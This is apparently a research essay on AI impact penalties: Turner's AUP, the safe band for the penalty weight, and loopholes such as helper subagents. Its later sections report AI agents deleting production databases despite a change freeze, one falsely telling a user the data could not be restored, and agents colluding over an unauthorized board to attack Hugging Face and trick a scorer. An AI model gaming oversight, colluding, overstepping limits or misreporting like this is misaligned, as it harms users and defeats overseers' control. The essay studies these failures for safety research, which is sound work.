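Several agents can each have a low impact but do serious harm together. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* lists this as a known issue, and *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) gives the example of robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor. Each robot causes little or no trouble alone, but several at once can block the corridor for people.

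Comparing each robot with its own inaction can miss this harm completely. If three robots fill a corridor that any two of them would block, people are stuck even if one of them stays away. Each robot's measured contribution to the blockage is therefore zero, and so is the penalty for it at any weight.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* instead starts from a joint penalty for the whole group. A program called a blame resolver divides the penalty by its estimate of each robot's share of the responsibility. This penalty covers the blocked corridor, but dividing it can make the right weight depend on the size of the group. Suppose a joint harm has an impact of 10 and each robot gains 0.5 by taking part. A single robot that bears the whole penalty stays out of it at any weight above 0.05. If 20 robots share the penalty equally, each robot's share of the impact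 is only 0.5, so the weight has to be above 1. At that weight, a useful plan that scores 0.5 with an impact of 1 is no longer worth doing. The robots also don't know about the side effects beforehand and learn about them from the joint penalty. That is acceptable for a blocked corridor but not for a harm that must never happen.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs. This should discourage them from deliberately combining their efforts, but it probably won't prevent their effects from adding up by accident. The same kind of indifference lets Alice and Bob deflect the asteroid, a very large impact made of two small ones. Armstrong and Levinstein call the suggestion a patch and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, whether or not the idea is safe.

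A single agent's impacts can also add up over time. Turner imagined a button that the agent expects to raise its task score by 0.5, at a penalty of 0.1. If the button keeps failing by chance, an agent that ignores past penalties when it makes each new plan will press it forever. Turner proposed subtracting past penalties from every plan except doing nothing, so that the agent gives up after about five presses. But the running total resets at the end of each period and covers only that one agent.

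### Measuring impact in paperclips

In 2018 Turner also proposed a way to make the weight adjust itself. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent estimates the impact c of sending that signal. The designers give it a budget of N such units, which sets the penalty weight at

λ = 1 / (N × c)

No plan can score more than 1, so the agent never chooses a plan with more than N paperclips' worth of impact. The designers start with N = 1 and raise it slowly. To stop the agent from inflating the unit of impact, c, any action it expects to increase c gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can score. The designers can also set c to the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, in case making a paperclip is unusually disruptive, and use the smallest value of c so far.

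Raising the budget by one unit at a time is much safer than subtracting a fixed amount from the weight. Going from N to N + 1 divides the weight by 1 + 1/N, so the first step halves the weight and each later step reduces it by a smaller proportion. If a paperclip has an impact of 0.01, the band in the three-plan example runs from a budget of 200 to 1,800, which gives the designers almost 1,600 safe budgets at which to stop.

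The unit also gives designers a starting value, which a known buffer does not. In 2020 Turner suggested starting R, or 1/λ, at the impact of one paperclip and raising it by that amount.

The paperclip unit handles one kind of movement well, in which all impacts change by the same factor. Suppose a new model of the world halves every impact, so that the useful plan has an impact of 0.5 and the catastrophe 5. The gap is still tenfold, but the safe band now runs from about 0.11 to 1, so an agent with a fixed weight of 0.1 would choose the catastrophe. A weight set by a budget of 1,000 paperclips also starts at 0.1, but it doubles to 0.2 because the paperclip's impact has halved too, and 0.2 is within the band.

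Measuring the budget in paperclips doesn't help if the catastrophe's impact falls and the paperclip's does not. When the catastrophe's impact drops from 10 to 3, the largest safe budget drops from 1,800 paperclips to 400, and an agent with a budget of 1,000 chooses the catastrophe. Turner imagined an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He expected its impact budget to stay roughly the same, but thought it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently. Such an agent might also be able to cause a catastrophe with less impact.

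### Dividing by the cost of doing nothing

Turner's 2020 revision was meant to keep the penalty meaningful for agents that are already very capable. An earlier version divided each change in ability by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. That number grows as the agent gains power, so the penalty shrinks when it matters most. The revision instead divides each gain in ability by what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. For an agent near the limit of its ability, the gain and the loss are both tiny, but their ratio can still be close to 1.

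His reason was that each further gain takes more resources once an agent has picked the low-hanging fruit, so the dangerous change from 0.9 to 0.99 needs far more power than the harmless one from 0.5 to 0.9. Here is how the three versions treat these two changes, if each takes a single action that is the best one available and brings no immediate reward:

| Version | Impact of 0.5 → 0.9 | Impact of 0.9 → 0.99 |
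|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Divided by the value after doing nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Divided by the cost of doing nothing for a step | About 1 | About 1 |

The revision is a clear improvement because the dangerous change no longer counts for less than the harmless one. But the two now count equally, and if Turner is right about how much power each change takes, the dangerous one should count for far more. The revised formula measures how closely the agent follows its best plan at each step, which indicates little about how much power that plan involves.

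The total penalty then depends heavily on the number of steps. The revised penalty ignores immediate reward and counts only gains in what the agent could achieve later. One reader asked how such an agent could do a job that pays off only after several steps, since every preparatory step makes it better able to reach its goal and is therefore penalized. Suppose a slow but harmless job takes 40 steps with an impact of 0.3 each, and a takeover takes ten steps with an impact of 1 each. The job's total impact is 12 and the takeover's is 10, so if the takeover also earns more reward, the agent prefers it at every penalty weight.

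Turner left open whether his revised formula would lead to mild behavior in complex environments. He tested it in a small grid world where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch. With an earlier formula, the agent disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1, but with the revised one it did so only at weights up to 0.125. Because the agent had no other way to reach its goal, the test couldn't show whether the revised formula leaves room for useful work.

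## The case that designers cannot find the safe band in advance

Even if a safe band exists, is fairly wide and stays where it is, designers still have to choose a penalty weight inside it before the agent does anything irreversible. They can find the upper edge by lowering the weight until the agent starts to do useful work, but they can't safely find the lower edge this way, because the first sign of crossing it is a catastrophe.

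### What designers learn by lowering the weight

In the three-plan example, the useful plan scores 0.5 with an impact of 1, and the catastrophe scores 1. Designers who start at 1,000 and keep halving the weight see an idle agent until they reach 0.488, where it begins to work. What happens next depends on the catastrophe's impact, which they don't know:

| Catastrophe's impact | Lower edge | Best plan at 0.488 | Best plan at 0.244 |
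|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | Useful plan | Useful plan |
| 2.1 | 0.455 | Useful plan | Catastrophe |

The designers see the same behavior in both cases until the next halving.

A test that passes without a catastrophe can still give the designers a lower bound on a catastrophe's impact. If the agent finds the exact best plan, and that plan is worth v after the penalty, no catastrophe can be worth more than v at that weight. A catastrophe that scores 1 before the penalty must therefore have an impact of at least (1 − v) / λ. At a weight of 0.488, v is 0.012, so the impact must be at least 2.02. Lower weights give stronger bounds, but the designers get each bound only by running the agent at that weight. To confirm by experiment that the catastrophe has an impact of 10, they would have to lower the weight to 0.056, the edge of the safe band.

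Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning the weight until the agent behaves as desired is generally not enough, and they give the same warning about other common tuning methods. One such method is to try values across the whole range and keep the best. For a penalty weight, some of those values could be below the lower edge of the safe band.

A defender can reply that designers never need to find the band's lower edge if they stop as soon as the agent is useful. That is true if the band exists and their steps are small enough, but if the band is empty, the agent's first action will be catastrophic.

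An agent might also behave well during tests so that people loosen the penalty later. Turner thought that starting with a small impact budget would help prevent this. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he argued that an AUP agent would not hold back to benefit a later version with a larger budget, because it would be penalized for the resulting extra impact. It would instead do as well as it could with the budget it had. This is a good reason to start with a heavy penalty, but it assumes that the agent actually maximizes the penalized score.

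### Harm that only the agent foresees

Designers may not notice at once that they have crossed the lower edge. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may know about long-term effects that its overseers do not foresee, so the overseers could misjudge where the safe range ends. Suppose a painting robot switches to a solvent that will poison a region's groundwater in twenty years. The designers see well-painted cars and may lower the penalty weight again. Naiff and Goel relate this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves.

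Turner's 2018 proposal could leave overseers with a record that omits some of an agent's bad impacts. He suggested that designers commit to leaving the agent on until its operating period ends, a failsafe stops it, or they see it behave badly. The agent would then have a strong reason to avoid anything they would disapprove of. But he added that if the agent still had small, bad impacts, it would be practically sure that nobody would find out. If so, a lack of complaints tells overseers little about whether the agent is having such impacts.

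Designers could instead look at the impact estimates the agent has to make for each plan. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. If painting a car normally has an impact of 1 and the solvent plan has an impact of 8, someone should examine the plan before the robot carries it out. This seems a practical answer to Naiff and Goel's worry, but only if the impact measure captures the harm and the agent doesn't distort its predictions. Naiff and Goel note that an agent has an incentive to alter its model of the world so that it "believes" its impact is low.

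### Evidence for the four numbers

Turner's buffer theorem would let designers calculate a safe band instead of searching for one. To use it, they would need the lowest and highest satisfactory scores, an upper limit on the impact of satisfactory plans, and a lower limit on the impact of catastrophes.

The lowest satisfactory score is mostly up to the designers. For a painting robot, they can look at paint jobs of varying quality, pick the worst one they would accept, and apply the scoring rule to it.

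The designers need evidence for the highest satisfactory score, such as a demonstration, because the guarantee relies on a plan that achieves it. If an older machine has painted a car harmlessly and the result scores 0.7, the designers know that 0.7 is possible. A more capable robot may find a better plan, but that would not weaken the guarantee.

Designers can use the same demonstration to find the impact of useful work. The theorem requires a limit that covers every satisfactory plan except dominated ones, and nobody could list all of those plans. But its proof requires only one plan that reaches the top score within the limit, so the designers can use the impact of the plan they have seen. They have to calculate that impact for the new agent, because AUP measures changes in an agent's own abilities, and the same paint job may change one machine's abilities more than another's.

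Designers cannot find the impact of the mildest catastrophe by imagining catastrophes and estimating the impact of each. An example shows only that the minimum is no higher than that example's impact. If they examine a thousand catastrophes and the mildest has an impact of 10, the next one they think of may have an impact of 2. They need a general argument that nothing catastrophic can happen below a certain impact, and Turner's link between catastrophe and power is an attempt at one.

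Simulation could help designers estimate the band's lower edge, but only for the catastrophes they simulate. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing an agent in a sequence of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, developers can run a trading AI on historical market data and then give it deliberately extreme inputs. Designers of a penalized agent could lower the penalty weight until the agent caused a catastrophe in the simulation, which would reveal the simulation's lower edge without hurting anyone. The real edge will be higher if the easiest real catastrophe uses a software flaw that the designers did not know about and so left out of the simulation.

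### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers of language models also have to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

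In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to predict some of these failures. They study the probability that the model will misbehave on each test prompt, which can vary between prompts even if the model never misbehaves in the test. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast behavior such as power-seeking actions for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

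*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to a similar problem. If a random query stays below a danger threshold with probability p, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − pⁿ. When one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, that chance is about 1% for 100 queries and 63% for 10,000.

Designers could try to extrapolate from near misses with an impact penalty too. In the three-plan example with a catastrophe of impact 10, the useful plan beats the catastrophe by 3.892 at a weight of 0.488 and by 1.696 at 0.244. The margin falls linearly with the weight, so designers can predict from these two safe measurements that it will reach zero at 0.056. They can therefore calculate the lower edge without going near it, but only for catastrophes they know about.

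Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts labeled toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for the riskiest prompts in all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They also point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. The mildest catastrophe could easily be such a rare case. A capable agent makes the problem harder, because it searches for the plan with the best score instead of encountering plans at random.

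Testers can look for rare failures by choosing inputs likely to cause them. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Designers face the same obstacle at the lower edge.

Their remedy is to train the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. In a small grid world with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of 14. The training compares forecasts from a small sample of tasks with results from a much larger one, so the rare traps probably have to occur in the larger sample. Designers have no comparable sample of real catastrophes.

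### When the estimated gap is wrong

In Turner's worked example, satisfactory scores run from 0.4 to 0.7 and catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of satisfactory plans. Suppose the designers believe this, but the true ratio is lower. If satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1, the upper edge is 0.3, and the theorem's refined criterion gives:

| True impact ratio | Guaranteed lower edge | Upper edge ÷ lower edge |
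|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The guarantee disappears once the true ratio is 3 or less. A safe band may still exist, and comparing catastrophes with the plan that scores 0.7 guarantees one at any ratio above 2. The designers could quite easily believe the ratio is well above 3 when it is not. If they overestimate the impact of the mildest catastrophe by a factor of two and underestimate the impact of useful work by the same factor, a ratio they believe is 10 is really 2.5.

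The consequences depend on the weight they choose. Take a useful plan that scores 0.7 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophe that scores 1. The agent avoids the catastrophe if its impact is above 1 + 0.3 / λ:

| Weight λ | Impact that the catastrophe must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 8.5 |

All five weights are safe if the true ratio is 10. Designers who choose 0.25 can overestimate the ratio more than fourfold and still have a safe weight, while those who choose 0.04 have almost no room for error.

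Naiff and Goel suggest that it is better to overestimate impact than to underestimate it, since overestimating only makes the agent less capable. This is sensible advice for a fixed limit on impact, but with a penalty it matters which plans the error affects. If the measure triples the impact of useful work and gets catastrophes right, a tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of about 3.3, and lowering the penalty's weight to get the agent working again could make a catastrophe its best plan.

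### Turner's case for an informal estimate

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, did not think designers could measure the gap exactly, but he replied that they need to know much less than it seems. They need a lower bound on the ratio between the impact of catastrophes and that of reasonable plans, and an idea of how much score reasonable plans can earn. If the ratio is at least 10, the guarantee is the same whether the ratio is 12 or a million. Designers don't have to list the agent's plans, work out when each one would become the best, or know how far the task score overvalues particular catastrophes.

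He conceded that people would still have to estimate the ratio informally, but called this "informal reasoning about the right thing". He was comparing it with designers telling themselves that the penalty was probably severe enough, and his approach is clearly better. Critics could refute a claim that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of useful work by finding a catastrophe with four times the impact. But a lower bound is a claim about every possible catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of, so it is much harder to establish than the word "only" suggests.

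In a forum exchange, a reader worried that the trade-off between task and penalty would be hard to set correctly, or even conservatively. Turner referred the reader to the theorem. The reader then asked whether designers could choose a modest target, such as making 50% more paperclips next year at the same cost, without worrying about reasonable plans that would exceed it. The reader also asked whether, instead of working out how extreme catastrophes could get, designers could simply count it as a catastrophe if humanity or the planet were destroyed or changed beyond recognition within a year. Turner confirmed both points.

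The modest target is a good idea if the task score gives little or no credit for exceeding it. The definition of catastrophe is more of a problem. Designers need to know the impact of the mildest catastrophe they must exclude, not the worst. Suppose human extinction has an impact of 10 and a takeover that leaves everybody alive has an impact of 3. If the definition covers only extinction, the designers will calculate a gap of 10 when they need to use 3. The one-year limit also leaves out slower disasters, including the delayed harm that Naiff and Goel describe. A conservative definition would have to be broad, which would make the gap smaller.

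### Choosing the first weight

Even if designers know the ratio, they still need a starting value. TurnTrout makes this point in an exercise about a team preparing to launch a capable AI. The team has proved that the buffer is 1, which it considers wide enough, and plans to start at R = 1, where R is the inverse of the penalty weight. One member suspects this is unsafe, but the team lead won't delay the launch without a specific reason. The reason to delay is that the buffer only describes the band's relative width, so nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe.

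Lindner and colleagues add that the weight generally has to convert between units, because the task reward and the penalty may measure quite different things. They say designers can also treat the weight as a statement of how badly they may have specified the task, or as the value that corresponds to a particular limit on impact. Neither interpretation gives designers a number unless they already know how wrong the specification might be or what limit would be safe.

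The theorem suggests a starting weight. If satisfactory scores run from 0.4 to 0.7 and useful work has an impact of 1, designers can start just below 0.3. The safer direction for an error in the impact estimate depends on how the estimate is used. When designers check that a band exists, it is safer to overestimate the impact of useful work, because that makes the gap look smaller. But if they have assumed a tenfold gap and wrongly believe that useful work has an impact of 10, they would start just below 0.03. At that weight, a catastrophe that scores 1 with a true impact of 10 is worth about 0.70 after the penalty, and the useful plan only about 0.67. When they choose the starting weight, it is therefore safer to underestimate the impact of useful work, because the agent will then do too little at first.

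Turner's other suggestion, an initial budget of one paperclip's worth of impact, requires far less knowledge. It is safe as long as no catastrophe has less impact than making a paperclip. In 2018 he also wanted designers to know, before they switched the agent on, the maximum impact they were allowing, and he thought AUP met this condition. But he acknowledged that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget allows until they try it. Designers who set a budget of 1,000 paperclips know the agent will stay within it, but they don't know whether a catastrophe would also fit within it.

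### The temptation to keep loosening the penalty

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who gave Turner feedback on the 2018 proposal, worried that people would not stop in time. Turner agreed that the scheme was "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". He still defended the adjustable budget because he saw no reliable, automatic way to find the lowest impact that was both workable and safe without bringing in human values. To him, a design without an adjustable budget seemed worse, since nobody would know beforehand how much impact it would tolerate, and he liked being able to learn from experiments. He left open whether some simple, general level of impact might be good enough.

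Experience can strengthen the temptation to loosen the penalty. The painting robot's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the penalty weight falls below 0.2, because the robot buys a better sprayer. The next improvement comes below 0.0375, when the robot takes over the city's industry. Designers who have loosened the penalty once and got better paint jobs have some reason to expect the same again, and they see no warning between the two weights.

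In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Turner noted that competing developers have reasons to cut corners on safety, and that loosening a penalty slowly takes more training time. If several developers can build powerful AI, the first to loosen the penalty too far or discard it "ends the game". If ten teams each independently have a 95% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

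## Whether impact measures place catastrophes far from useful plans

In a 2018 forum discussion, Turner challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and wrote that he had yet to see one. The catastrophe gap argument holds only if no such outcome exists, because a single catastrophe that the measure scores too low can close the gap. The size of the gap therefore depends on the impact measure as well as the world. Even if Turner is right that agents cause catastrophes by seeking power, the penalty depends only on the measured impact.

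### Moving planets and killing people

A measure of physical change can score a catastrophe as having less impact than useful work. In the orbit problem that Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, an AI's work will slightly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, which displaces far more mass than killing everyone would. All living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth as much as the Earth. Armstrong added that nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to offset its effect on the orbits.

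A heavier penalty makes this worse. Suppose painting a car scores 0.5 before the penalty but has an impact of 1 because it shifts the orbits. Painting the car and then killing everyone to correct the shift also scores 0.5, but has an impact of 0.001. After the penalty, the second plan scores higher at every weight above zero, and its lead grows with the weight.

Designers could track many features of the world instead of mass, but they would have to decide how to compare changes in different features. In one of Naiff and Goel's formulas, impact is the expected size of the largest change in any feature. Suppose one feature is a planet's position and another is the number of living people. If the designers record positions in millimetres, a shift of a million kilometres is a change of 10¹², which is larger than the loss of 8 billion people. In kilometres, the same shift is only 10⁶, which is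 smaller than that loss. To choose sensible units, the designers have to know that lives matter more than the positions of planets, which is knowledge about human values.

Designers may not need much information about human values. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about how big an event is than about whether it is good. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. A cautious measure could use the highest impact that any person would assign to a plan, which would almost certainly give extinction a high score. It would also raise the score of useful work that anybody feels strongly about, so the gap between catastrophes and useful plans might still be small. They also suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

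Shah accepted Armstrong's point that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but thought the conclusion was weak. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot of information about what people value. Shah thought an AI could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant who knows a fair amount about what their employer wants and asks when unsure. If he is right, the orbit problem is a good objection to measures that ignore human values completely, but not to all measures of physical change.

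### When the auxiliary goals miss a gain in power

AUP largely avoids the orbit problem, because an orbital shift a billion years from now hardly affects what an agent can achieve. But AUP uses auxiliary goals as a proxy for power, and an agent can gain power without changing how well it can achieve those goals.

Turner showed this with the goal of staying switched on, which is usually a good stand-in. But an agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans with a low penalty will favor any plan that helps its real goal and leaves its measured ability to survive unchanged. Turner imagined an agent that sets up an outside limit on its own survival that applies only if the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake. The agent could then gain enormous power over people without changing its measured impact.

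Turner's fix was to drop the stand-in and measure how well the agent could achieve its own goal. An agent usually wants power in order to do better at that goal, and the new measure includes any such improvement. The agent can therefore no longer become better at its goal while holding the measured quantity down. Turner also pointed out that a penalty can only subtract from the task score. If the most an agent could achieve on its goal is 0.6, no plan can be worth more than 0.6 after the penalty, so limiting what the agent could achieve also limits its penalized score.

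Even with the fix, some catastrophes can have a low measured impact. The revised penalty ignores immediate reward. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as possible in a single step. A catastrophe that gives the agent immediate reward without improving its prospects for later reward has a measured impact of zero.

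Shah had a more basic doubt about the revised formula. It measures the agent's ability to get what it wants, but a catastrophe happens when people lose the ability to get what they want. The formula therefore protects people only if it keeps the agent's power low in general, and Shah didn't expect it to do that unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

### Helpers that the agent does not control

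Armstrong objects that a second system can hold the power. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a powerful helper that the agent creates but does not command may add nothing to the agent's measured impact.

His 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* illustrates this with a robot in a grid world. The robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its measured power rises if it comes within eight squares of a red button, so under a heavy penalty it has to take a long route to the blue one. A helper robot can take the short route past the red button without any penalty, because the measure depends only on how quickly the first robot could reach the red button.

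Counting the helper's power as well would be a difficult fix, because the designers would have to define in advance what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could do the same job. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose to go elsewhere.

The agent does have to give up some control, because if it could order the helper to the red button, the helper's abilities would count as its own. Armstrong argues more generally that AUP depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower its measured impact by restricting its own future choices, with or without a helper. This weakens a rule against being able to do something into a rule against doing it. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything.

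The problem affects some measures much more than others. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and her colleagues developed, penalizes an agent only for losing the ability to reach possible states of the world:

| Measure | What it penalizes | Effect of an independent helper |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Gains and losses in the agent's abilities | The limit on gains mostly fails, but the limit on losses holds |
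| Relative reachability | Losses in what the agent can reach | The limit holds, but it never covered gains in power |
| A long list of world features | Changes in the world | None, because the measure covers changes that a helper causes |

The catastrophe gap argument depends on the limit on gains, since a takeover is a gain in power. Suppose a takeover through a helper scores 1 and has a measured impact of 0.5. The agent then prefers the takeover to a useful plan that scores 0.5 and has an impact of 1, whatever the penalty weight.

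Measures based on world features are also somewhat vulnerable to this kind of objection. In the 2018 discussion, a reader imagined a system that gathered only resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the light of distant stars, and cancelled out every change the measure would detect. That would be far harder than building an ordinary helper, but the argument is about agents that may be very capable.

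When Armstrong restated his objection as a problem about agents that restrict their own future actions, Turner replied "I basically agree" and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do this. He was still fairly optimistic, because earlier problems that people said doomed AUP had usually turned out to be fixable design choices. But he allowed that this problem remained after all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder. Until somebody finds a design that removes the incentive, nobody can assume that AUP gives every takeover a high score.

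### Harms that take little power and jobs that take a lot

Some harms might need neither a helper nor much power. Another reader in the 2018 discussion worried that an AI might cause extreme suffering to extort something from people. This could require less physical activity than the AI's normal work, and it might even be the lowest-impact way to achieve some goals.

Turner replied that AUP would penalize the agent both for gaining power through extortion and for making people more likely to switch it off. The agent would need to be almost certain of keeping the scheme secret, which is impossible if it threatens the people who control it. The reader then suggested that it could threaten a different group and force them to keep quiet. Turner answered that this depended on what the agent wanted from them. These are sensible reasons to expect AUP to discourage extortion, but they don't establish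 a minimum impact for it. Turner also acknowledged that impact measures do nothing about suffering within an AI's own reasoning, partly because the usual formal models treat thinking as having no effects.

Leaking a password is a more ordinary example of a harm with a small footprint. The leak may take one line of text and give the agent no new abilities. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving AI agents and files, points out that it can't be undone once an outsider has read the password.

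Useful work can also have a high impact. An agent that maintains a company's servers needs administrator access, which would help it achieve almost any goal, including harmful ones. Suppose getting this access and doing the job has an impact of 8, while a takeover has an impact of 10. A safe band then exists only if the job's score is more than 80% of the takeover's.

The measured impact of useful work also depends on how the agent models the world. Shah imagined that people cared so much about being better than machines at the board game Go that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, was a catastrophe. He asked how a measure that included no information about human values could detect this. Turner replied that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people could still beat a Go program, if only by shutting it off. He expected winning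 to have little impact for an agent whose model represented Go as a game running on a computer. But if the model contained only the game, the designers would probably have to keep raising the agent's impact allowance until it played well enough.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Modern AI agents have caused enough damage to show how close a harmful act can be to the assigned one. There is no public evidence that developers trained any of the agents described below with an impact penalty, so their behavior doesn't show whether such a penalty works. Nor has anyone calculated the impact of their actions. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, mainly because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends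 AUP to agents that see only part of the world, but the result is theoretical.

In office work, the harmful act is often nearly identical to the requested one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one task, the user asked for an email to be forwarded, but two emails had the same subject, and the agent forwarded one without asking which the user meant. Forwarding the wrong email changes the world about as much as forwarding the right one. The researchers recorded whether the user had authorized each change but did not try to measure how much harm it did.

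Coding agents behave similarly. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between deleting temporary files the agent generated, which a user may want, and deleting unrelated files in the same folder, which the user does not want. A measure that counted deleted files could give both acts the same score.

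These acts differ in whether they were permitted, and an impact measure doesn't detect permission. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorization, not capability. According to a summary of that research in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a statement of what it was allowed to do. Removing the statement did not change how much any action would affect the world. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that purged a Meta safety director's emails. She believed it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its conversation history. If she had approved the deletions, their measured impact would have been the same.

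None of this counts much against the catastrophe gap argument, which doesn't require a penalty to prevent minor mistakes. Deleting a company's database is a better test. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted the production database of an application it was helping to build, although the user had declared a freeze on changes. *SNARE* (2026) cites an incident report that puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that the agent told the user the data could not be restored, but that the platform's rollback function restored it.

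An AUP penalty could have scored this deletion much higher than ordinary coding, because losing the data would prevent the agent from achieving any goal that required it. For that to happen, some of the auxiliary goals would have to require the data, and the agent would have to consider the loss before acting. If the agent already believed that nobody could restore the data, it should have predicted a large impact.

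In another case, from February 2026, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club when it ran a destroy command using an out-of-date record of what existed. The command deleted the production database and its automated backups, and the data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. If the agent had estimated its impact from the same record, it could easily have predicted very little damage. In a similar accident, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong and deleted a user's home directory. The penalty applies to the plan that the agent thinks it is carrying out, so a mistake like this gets the same penalty as the plan it intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggests that agents often overlook the damage even afterwards. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had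 gone wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 knew that they were exceeding their assignment. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test that required each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

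The attack and the assigned work both involved breaking into software, but the attack required much more power. The test called for an exploit against one program in an isolated environment, whereas the attack let the agents run their own code on another company's servers and move through its systems. That access would help with many goals, so the attack as a whole would probably have scored much higher than the test on a measure of power. This is the best evidence in these cases for Turner's view that power separates serious harm from ordinary work.

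The score for each agent could still have been low. About 700 agents took part, and the attack would probably have gone ahead if almost any one of them had done nothing, so comparing an agent's actions with its own inaction would show little difference. The blocked corridor has the same problem. Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Turner's revised formula might have given these agents no penalty, because the experiments increased the group's capability and not their own.

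One agent coordinated much of the earlier effort to trick the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. If the other agents reliably obeyed it, AUP would count some of their abilities as the coordinator's, but not what they chose to do for the group without being told to. This resembles Armstrong's helper problem, except that no agent had to build the helpers.

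### A lower bound on the impact of every catastrophe

To settle whether the gap exists, researchers would need an impact measure with a proven or well-tested lower bound on the score of every catastrophe. Overman and Bayati show how designers could use such a bound. Let κ be the lowest impact of any harmful action, and let B be the most task score that any action can gain over a safe default, such as doing nothing. Every penalty weight λ is then safe if

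λ ≥ B / κ

If B is 1 and κ is 10, any weight of at least 0.1 is safe. This threshold is essentially the lower edge in Turner's simple criterion. But if one harmful action has an impact of only 0.01, the guarantee requires a weight of 100. At that weight, a useful plan that scores 0.5 is worth doing only if its impact is below 0.005.

Overman and Bayati calculate impact from the scores that several overseers, such as smaller AI models, give to each action. They prove that errors in these scores can reduce κ by at most twice the total error. If the total error is 3, a lower bound of 10 could fall to 4, and the safe weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. Errors of the same size could also raise the measured impact of a useful plan from 1 to 7. If that plan scored 0.5, it would be worth doing only at weights below about 0.07, so a weight high enough to be safe might stop the agent from carrying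 it out.

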